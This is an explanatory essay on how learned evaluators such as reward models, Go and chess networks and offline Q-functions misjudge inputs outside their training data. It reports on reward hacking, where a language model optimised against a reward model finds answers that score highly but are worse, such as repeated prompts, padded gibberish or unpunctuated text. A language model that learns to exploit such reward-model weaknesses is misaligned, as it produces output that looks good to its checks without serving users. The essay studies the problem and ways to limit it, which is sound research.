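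*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that a reward model was overconfident about slightly unfamiliar answers but very well calibrated on extremely unfamiliar ones. This could be explained by scores drifting towards a constant as answers become less familiar. If two strange answers get about the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, which is reasonable when the model can't tell them apart. This drift wouldn't help when optimisation compares a strange answer with a familiar one.

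Malik and colleagues tested how well reward models handle new prompts, most of which came from unpublished conversations with real users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on an older, widely used benchmark, but part of the drop is because the new test is harder, with four answers to choose from instead of two. Across 113 reward models, scores on the new test had a 0.87 correlation with performance at choosing the best of 16 answers.

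Malik and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, and benchmark scores predicted those results much less well. Decent and good reward models improved the language model about equally, provided that they matched it. Results were much worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the language model, and worst when it was built from a different language model, even if it had a top benchmark score. A coverage gap would explain the effect of different prompts. Starting from another language model changes how a reward model generalises, so it could worsen results even if the training comparisons were identical.

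Reward models sometimes give high scores to text that no sensible person would prefer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. Three leading reward models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 79% to 100% of the pairs of answers, depending on the model.

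### Groups of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores or penalising disagreement should help. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), ten separately developed models ranked one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and their rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer.

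Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that improving answers according to one reward model often didn't improve them according to another trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members were pretrained from different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning differed. But every member still scored some kinds of bad answer too highly, because separate pretraining varies how the models extrapolate without adding the comparisons missing from the training data.

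*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Choosing new training examples by that uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because the ensemble's members were too similar, having all started from the same language model.

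Bukharin and colleagues measured whether disagreement between two reward models indicates low quality. On ordinary answers, disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with a gold model's score, so it was almost useless. The correlation was −0.70 on answers they found by searching for ones that the first model scored highly and the second scored low. Because of how those answers were chosen, the stronger correlation may mainly show that the second model judged them well. The researchers acknowledge that their search can miss bad answers that all the reward models overrate.

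### Long answers and biased labels

Language models trained with reward models often write answers that are too long. One possible cause is a gap in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers are better up to 500 words, and the training comparisons contain nothing longer. A reward model that continues the trend in a straight line will overrate a 2,000-word answer. Adding comparisons with very long answers would correct this error.

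Biased labels can produce the same behaviour even without a gap in the training data. If the people making the comparisons see many 2,000-word answers and prefer them because they look thorough, the reward model learns that preference correctly. More comparisons from the same people would only strengthen it.

Length may also correlate with something useful, such as the amount of information. The reward model can then learn to reward length itself, much as a chess evaluator can fail to distinguish material from compensation. To separate length from information, the training data must include answers with equally good information but different lengths.

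In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so biased labels can't explain why its score fell. With human feedback, people may also choose answers that only seem to be what they want.

Length isn't the only source of over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on length, as expected if they rely on simple features. But correcting for length during training didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

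Developers could test for a gap by showing the original labellers new pairs in which one answer is far longer than any in the training data. If the labellers prefer the shorter answer and the reward model prefers the longer one, the labels didn't cause the error. If the labellers and the model both prefer the longer answer but careful experts don't, the error comes from the labels.

### No final result to check

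When KataGo predicted a win and then lost its ring of stones, the result of the game revealed the error. Most text has no comparable result. A mathematics answer can be marked right or wrong, as in Huang's experiments, but no rule decides which of two pieces of advice is better. If a language model starts writing in a new way, the reward model isn't corrected until someone compares the new answers.

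A reward model's score also means less on its own than a chess evaluation does. A chess evaluation of 0 means that the game is level, but developers choose where a reward model's zero falls. If the model scores Ukrainian answers too high or too low relative to English ones, the error does no harm when the model only ranks answers in one language, but it becomes serious when a developer sets the same pass mark for both.

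How often a reward model appears to have been fooled depends on who checks. Bukharin's team tried to fool the reward model that accepted gibberish in the middle of long answers, and human judges confirmed success in 83% of the pairs they checked. The figure was 71% when the language model DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, and only 24% when the judge was a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

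## Ways to close a gap or limit its damage

Developers who know their training data lacks a type of input can often generate it. KataGo's self-play has included unusual games since 2019 because people use the program to analyse amateur games, which contain handicaps and blunders that two copies of KataGo would hardly ever produce.

### Adding the missing examples

In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second, usually about seven. KataGo draws the komi for each training game from a bell curve centred on 7 (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The standard deviation is normally 1, but in 5% of games it is 10. About a third of those games, or 1.6% of the total, start with a komi more than ten points away from 7.

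Another setting gives Black up to three free moves in 5% of games. In 90% of these, KataGo then adjusts komi to compensate White and make the game fair again. The same pattern makes strong players' chess games a poor guide to the value of material. KataGo has a better chance of separating the effect of the extra stones from that of komi, because komi has its own input and also varies in games without free moves. Still, at most 0.5% of games, or about 21,000 of the 4.2 million in KataGo's main 2019 run, start with free moves and no compensation.

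KataGo also plays some deliberately odd openings. In 5% of games, after about nine moves on a full-size board, it picks three to ten moves at random, plays the one its network rates highest, and adjusts komi to compensate. In 2.5% of positions it tries an alternative move, and about one in 20 of those moves is completely random. The resulting positions usually get their label from a search rather than a game result. If the network misjudges the position after a blunder and the search doesn't correct it, the label contains the same error.

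KataGo doesn't resign in self-play. When one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches less and keeps fewer of the positions for training, down to about a tenth of them when that chance is close to zero. AlphaGo Zero's training data included a similar share of such positions, but all from games it played with resignation switched off.

Wu thought these settings very likely had only a limited effect on strength, but this was an expectation rather than a measurement. Strength in even games would also be a poor test, because such games rarely reach the positions in question.

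Some of KataGo's later training games are uneven in a different way, because one side may search up to eight times as many positions as the other. According to the forum discussion *KataGo new run* (2020), the weaker side still plays as well as it can. The network also receives an input indicating which side has the search advantage, which Leela's odds networks had to infer from colour.

Tan and Watkinson Medina recommend a 40% share of imbalanced positions, but they didn't test other shares. Their gain of about 100 Elo came from replacing a handwritten evaluator with a network, so it doesn't show whether 40% is better than 10%. A proper test would be to train the same network on equally large datasets with different shares of material deficits, then measure its Elo and its errors on lopsided positions. The 318-Elo deficit of Stockfish's small network on ordinary positions suggests that the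 share could also be too high.

### Repairing one known weakness

When users find a position that KataGo misjudges, its developer, Wu, can add it to the training. *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (lightvector, 2021) describes doing this every month or so. KataGo starts self-play games from the supplied positions and learns from how they turn out, so nobody has to tell it the right move. Wu later used the same approach against the ring attack.

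An earlier experiment shows how much training it can take to repair one gap. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection from 1713, may be the hardest Go problem ever composed, and earlier programs failed at it almost completely. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that Wu continued KataGo's training with about 70% of its games starting from this problem or its variations. After a week on 28 graphics processors, KataGo found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered and suggested three new ones. In a few lines its estimates were still far too confident or not confident enough, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to find the right move.

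That week's work on a single problem took nearly 40% as much computing as all of KataGo's main run. Another developer later spent close to a year training a stronger network on the same problem, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*.

Extra training on one type of position can also make an evaluator worse at others. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network trained on small boards for several months with three graphics processors. The starting positions for its training games included known blind spots, handicap positions and positions from games between unequal opponents. In some tests it was as much as 200 Elo stronger at 9-by-9 than KataGo's main networks, but its judgement on the full 19-by-19 board got worse. Its developers had included a tiny number of games on boards from 7-by-7 to 11-by-11 so that it wouldn't entirely forget how board size matters, but these didn't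 prevent the decline. They also expected it to have a few new blind spots even on small boards.

The 30% of games that were ordinary in the *Igo Hatsuyoron* experiment served the same purpose. A developer who adds examples to fill a gap therefore has to keep testing the evaluator on everything else and decide how much ordinary strength to give up for the repair.

### Why reweighting can't fill an empty region

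Instead of collecting new examples, developers can make existing ones count for more. If each input x gets a weight w(x), the training objective becomes

R_w(f) = Σ w(x) · P(x) · (average penalty for f at x).

When P(x) is zero, the term is zero no matter how large the weight is. To imitate a situation in which inputs appear with probabilities Q(x), the usual method sets the weight to Q(x)/P(x), which also fails inside a coverage gap because it divides by zero.

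Reweighting can help with a rare type, but the examples don't become more varied. Suppose a type makes up one in a million of a billion positions, and a developer wants it to count as if it were one in a hundred. Each of its 1,000 examples then needs a weight of about 10,000. One wrong label among them does as much harm as 10,000 wrong labels elsewhere. A standard measure of how much information a weighted sample holds is

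(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which comes to about ten million here. In other words, an average over the billion weighted positions is about as reliable as an average over ten million unweighted ones.

Weighting the training examples may not change the final network. A network flexible enough to fit every label exactly can reach zero loss under any set of weights, so the weights affect which examples it learns first more than which functions fit the data.

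During the *Igo Hatsuyoron* training, KataGo gave extra weight to positions where its network's predicted moves differed most from the search's choice. Wu had found earlier that this helped slightly. The method can find mistakes only in positions that KataGo has played.

### Building in what is already known

Nobody needs a neural network to discover that rooks are valuable. A developer can add up the material with ordinary code and train the network only on the difference between that total and the correct score. With the two-weight evaluator from earlier, where m is material and k the strength of the attack, the score becomes

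s = m + a·m + b·k.

If every training position has level material, the weight *a* keeps its starting value. With *a* close to zero, the evaluator correctly scores a two-rook deficit at about −10. A penalty on large weights also helps, because shrinking *a* towards zero leaves the built-in value of material intact. Without the built-in term, the same penalty made the evaluator ignore material.

However, training can partly undo this knowledge. Suppose every material deficit in the data comes with exactly enough attack to compensate for it, so that k = −m and every label is 0. The error is then zero whenever b = 1 + a. Starting from a = b = 0, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount in opposite directions and stops at a = −½ and b = ½. The evaluator now scores a lost queen with no attack at −4.5, which is much better than 0, but training has cancelled half of the material count.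 Adding a few positions with an attack and level material would fix b at 1 and restore the full value.

The built-in rule can also be wrong. It counts extra material as an advantage even in a fortress, where that material can't force a win. Stockfish's old handwritten formula made this mistake. The network has to learn a correction that cancels the extra material, and it may not learn one if fortresses are rare in the data.

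Ordinary code gives KataGo a safer kind of knowledge by marking, in the network's inputs, stones that the opponent can capture by an unbroken series of threats and areas that stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes there. These marks are correct in any position, including unfamiliar ones. Wu found that such inputs significantly improved learning, but they cover only what the code can establish. For example, one set of inputs marks stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, so a large ring with six liberties gets no mark and the network has to count those liberties itself.

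Building symmetry into an evaluator lets it apply what it learns from one position to equivalent ones. Tan and Watkinson Medina pass White's pieces and Black's pieces through the same first layer, so whatever that layer learns about a rook applies to both colours. This can fill a gap that concerns only one colour. But examples where the side to move is ahead don't teach the evaluator about being behind, because swapping the colours also swaps whose turn it is. If White is a rook ahead and to move, the swapped position has Black a rook ahead and to move. Symmetry also doesn't help if the data contain no lopsided positions for either colour, because an evaluator that scores them all as level still satisfies it.

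Chess engines also use an approximate symmetry between left and right. The chess engine *Leorik* mirrors the board and groups the king's squares into five regions that share weights. One region covers 40 of the 64 squares, including most of those where a king rarely stands while many pieces are on the board. When the king is on a rare square, the engine can then use weights learned from other squares in the same region. *Devlog of Leorik* reports a gain of about 30 Elo from mirroring and regions together, although the engine slows somewhat whenever the king crosses a boundary. More regions would allow finer distinctions but leave fewer examples for each.

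Chess endgame tables remove the need for an evaluator, but only once seven or fewer pieces remain, and Go has no comparable tables for the full game. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) checked the program's moves with an exact solver, which works only on endgame puzzles with a special structure. Such exact methods are perhaps more useful for finding an evaluator's errors or labelling new training data than for replacing the evaluator during a game.

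### Handing over to another evaluator

A developer who trusts an evaluator only within a certain range can use another one outside it:

score(s) = f(s) if t(s) ≤ T, and h(s) otherwise,

where f is the main evaluator, h the backup, t some measurement of the position and T the limit. Stockfish has used rules like this with material as the measurement. The backup doesn't have to be very good. If f scores a two-rook deficit as level, a simple count of the pieces is a large improvement.

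But t has to measure what makes f unreliable. Material difference is a reasonable choice if f has never trained on large deficits. If f has seen queen deficits only with compensation, though, the data may appear to cover every deficit up to nine points. A developer who therefore sets the limit above nine will miss queen deficits without compensation. Stockfish's second check failed differently, because it relied on the small network's own score.

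Search can also exploit the boundary between f and the backup. Suppose the backup takes over at a lead of five pawns and only counts material. A program that is 4.5 pawns ahead can keep the pressure on, which f correctly scores at +3, or win another pawn and let the opponent set up a fortress. The fortress is a draw, but the backup scores it at +5.5, so the program chooses it. Blending the two scores gradually around the limit would remove the jump but not the error, because the backup would still determine the score once the lead was large enough.

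Detectors of unfamiliar inputs seem to offer a more general measurement, but false alarms are expensive when gap positions are rare. Take a million positions, of which 1,000 come from the gap, and a detector that flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. It flags 950 gap positions and 49,950 familiar ones. If the backup reduces the error by five pawns on each gap position and adds 0.2 pawns on each familiar one, the switch removes 4,750 pawns of error and adds 9,990. The average therefore gets worse, even with a detector that is much better than most. (A chess program might still benefit, since search seeks out overrated positions and a few of them can do more harm than thousands of small errors.)

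Switching between networks works best when the program can measure the relevant feature exactly and the feature stays fixed during the game, as board size does in Go. KataGo's *Extra Networks* includes one network for 9-by-9 boards and another for boards larger than 19-by-19. On boards with more than 30 lines per side, the official networks start to behave "nonsensically", and the large-board network almost always beats them. A user can pick the right network before the first move, so a search never compares scores from different networks.

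Even the specialist network may be unreliable on the largest boards in its range. Its trainer warned that it might mishandle small details on boards with 40 or more lines. Another network, released in September 2025, seems to have been optimised for games against very strong programs, and the KataGo project warns that it might play poorly when behind or in some unfamiliar situations. That warning isn't a measured result, but it is what one would expect from training on games between equals.

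Each specialist also needs continuing work. The people who run Leela's odds bots retune the settings for every new network and every handicap, then play test games to decide whether the new network is worth using, as one of them describes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

### Training the evaluator to be pessimistic

In offline reinforcement learning, developers often can't collect the missing examples. A hospital, for example, can't try an untested treatment just to improve its training data. Developers can still make an agent avoid actions the data don't support by lowering the estimated values of those actions.

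If there are few enough states to count, the rule is simple. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) subtracts a penalty at every update:

Q(s, a) ← r − b(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state).

Here r is the average recorded reward and b(s, a) is the penalty. The error in an average of n examples is typically proportional to 1/√n, so with four times as many examples, the penalty can be half as large. With no examples, the penalty must be large enough to rule out every possible overestimate. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, total values lie between −100 and 100, so the penalty must be 200.

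Counting doesn't work for images or chess positions, which almost never repeat. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a penalty to the loss of the network that estimates Q:

α · (E_agent[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − label)²].

All the states s come from the dataset. E_agent averages over the actions the agent would currently choose in those states, so training lowers the values of those actions. E_data averages over the recorded actions, and because of the minus sign, training raises their values. The squared error is the ordinary training loss on bootstrapped labels, and the constant α sets the penalty's weight relative to that loss.

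If the agent chooses actions in the same proportions as the data, the two averages cancel. If it prefers an action that the data seldom contain, they don't. With a separate table entry for each state and action, the loss is smallest when

Q(s, a) = label − α · (π(a) / β(a) − 1),

where π(a) is how often the agent chooses the action in that state and β(a) is how often the data contain it. An action that makes up 1% of the data and half of the agent's choices loses 49α. An action that makes up 99% of the data and the other half of the choices gains about 0.5α.

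The version that Kumar and colleagues mostly used replaces E_agent[Q(s, a)] with log Σ e^Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum, averaged over the recorded states. Suppose a recorded action has an estimated value of 1 and an unrecorded one has 10, as in the earlier example of a false label. More than 99.9% of the downward push then acts on the unrecorded action. The ordinary loss doesn't counter that push, so the action's value falls until it is no longer much higher than the others.

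Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, then with high probability the estimated value of following the agent's choices is no higher than the true value in any recorded state. Individual actions can still be overrated, especially common ones. The basic proof also assumes that every action has a positive probability in the data at each recorded state. An action from a complete coverage gap has β(a) = 0, so the formula above would divide by zero. In practice, training lowers such an action's value by an amount that depends on the neural network's design and on how long it trains.

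The researchers compared estimated and true values on three datasets for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The table shows the estimated value minus the true value, so a positive number is an overestimate. Each ensemble used the lowest estimate from its networks.

| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| The same without raising recorded actions | −151 | −23 | −157 |
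| Ensemble of 2 | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Ensemble of 20 | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
| BEAR, which keeps to actions like those in the data | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |

Even taking the lowest of 20 networks' estimates left enormous overestimates. The networks learned from labels that contained the same kind of error, so all 20 estimates could be far too high.

Good estimates led to good behaviour mainly when the data were mixed. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, conservative Q-learning scored 110.5 on Hopper data that combined random and expert behaviour, while no other method tested scored above 11.1. On purely expert data, copying the actions did about as well. On purely random data, conservative Q-learning scored 10.8 and another method scored 12.0. Pessimism can help a learner pick out good behaviour only if the dataset already contains it.

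### States outside the data

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unfamiliar actions only in recorded states. This is enough during training, because the labels refer only to states in the dataset. But once the agent is in use, a small error or an unusual disturbance can take it to a state outside the dataset, where the penalty provides no guidance on how to act.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, added a second penalty that lowers values in unfamiliar states and raises them in recorded ones. The agent should then prefer actions that lead back towards the data. To find unfamiliar states, they trained several networks to predict what happens next and looked for disagreement, so the method can miss a state if the networks make the same mistake. They report better results than methods that only penalise unfamiliar actions, but note that the error in unseen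 states can't be bounded because the data contain no rewards from them.

*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that conservative Q-learning is often too pessimistic in practice. Its method uses a learned model to predict states one step away from the recorded ones, and lowers the values of those states. This surrounds the data with low values without the model having to predict far ahead. The method did better than conservative Q-learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Its guarantee again applies only to states that have some probability in the data, so the values of states just outside the data depend on how the network extrapolates.

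A chess developer can do better than assigning a low value to every position one step outside the dataset. The rules give the exact position after any move, and a search can usually give it a reasonable score, so the developer can add those positions to the dataset with real labels. Tan and Watkinson Medina's algorithm does something similar when it tries every legal move.

### Pessimism against an opponent

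Chess and Go are zero-sum games, so a low score for White is a high score for Black. A penalty that lowers the scores of unfamiliar positions can therefore make one of the players seek them out.

Suppose White can move to a familiar position worth +1 for White, or to an unfamiliar one worth 0. The program scores each position from the point of view of the player to move, which is Black after either move. It subtracts a penalty of 3 from the unfamiliar position, giving −3 for Black. The search then reverses the sign to get +3 for White, which is higher than +1, so the penalty leads White to choose the position it was meant to discourage.

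To avoid this, the program needs two numbers for each position, a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value for the player to move. When the search goes back one move, they swap places:

L(s) = the largest value of −U(s′), and U(s) = the largest value of −L(s′),

over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach. In the example, the unfamiliar position might have L = −3 and U = +3 for Black. White's guaranteed value there is −3, so a cautious White chooses the familiar +1. If Black had the same choice in another part of the search, the program would use the other bound and Black would be cautious too.

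These bounds are only as reliable as the ones the program starts with, and an ensemble can supply a range that is far too narrow. Bounds that do contain the true value can be too wide to be useful. If an opponent can force the game into unfamiliar positions after any move, every move may have the same very low lower bound, leaving the program no basis for choosing between them.

Caution on both sides also keeps self-play from producing the games that would show what unfamiliar positions are worth, because both players avoid them. An outside opponent, such as the one that beat KataGo, can still enter those positions. The problem of signs doesn't arise when a language model is optimised against a reward model. No opponent benefits from a low score, so a single lower bound is enough.

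### What a coverage coefficient guarantees

Researchers who study offline learning measure a gap by comparing how often a policy, a rule for choosing actions, would meet each situation with how often the data contain it. In the notation of Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, the coverage coefficient is

C = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

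over all states s, actions a and policies π that the learner might consider. Here d_π(s, a) is the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a, and μ(s, a) is the probability of the same pair in the data. If any policy can reach a situation that the data never contain, C is infinite.

A finite C limits how much worse an evaluator can do in use than on its training distribution. Let e(s, a) be its squared error. Then

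Σ d_π · e = Σ (d_π / μ) · μ · e ≤ C · Σ μ · e,

so the average error in use is at most C times the average error on the data. With C = 10,000, an average squared error of 0.0001 on the data could become 1 in use. For a chess engine, d_π would have to describe the positions its search scores and not just those that appear on the board, which makes C much larger.

Bootstrapping makes the problem harder because the labels change along with the evaluator. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that repeatedly computes new labels and fits them, has a guarantee if C is finite and the set of candidate evaluators satisfies a condition called completeness. Completeness means that whenever the method computes labels from one candidate, some candidate in the set matches those labels exactly. Xie and colleagues explain that under these conditions the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially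 with the length of the task, the accuracy required and C, grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

This form of C requires the data to cover everything that any policy might do, but some methods need the data to cover only one good policy. Pessimism makes that possible, since an agent that avoids poorly covered actions doesn't need accurate values for them. In a game, the data must cover both one player's good moves and the positions that result when the opponent answers badly or strangely, because the opponent chooses half of the moves.

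Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that good coverage and a correct candidate are not enough without completeness. They constructed a family of problems with two actions, a coverage coefficient of at most 16 and only two candidate evaluators. For every policy, one of the two gives exactly the right values. In ordinary prediction, a handful of labelled examples should be enough to choose between two candidates. Here, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to S^(1/3), where S is the number of states. Multiplying the number of states by a million therefore raises this lower limit a hundredfold, even if the coverage coefficient stays the same.

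The difficulty comes from over-coverage, Foster and colleagues' term for data that include states no policy could reach in the actual problem. No single example shows that these states are irrelevant. They create misleading correlations, and a learner needs a great many examples to work out how actions lead from one state to another.

A second theorem covers the more realistic case where the data come from behaviour that someone has carried out, so they can't contain unreachable states. The required number of examples then grows at least as fast as the smallest of three quantities: roughly S^(1/3), 2^(C/32), and 2^(1/(1−γ)), the last of which depends on how far ahead rewards matter. This obstacle is weaker when coverage is good, because 2^(C/32) is then small. It is only 4 at C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, but about a million at C = 640.

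The impossibility result assumes the learner has only the recorded examples. Foster and colleagues note that some known methods need only good coverage and correct candidates if the learner can start from the recorded states and try actions. A robot or a hospital usually can't do that, but a game program can set up any position and play on. KataGo does this whenever its developer gives it a position it has misjudged.
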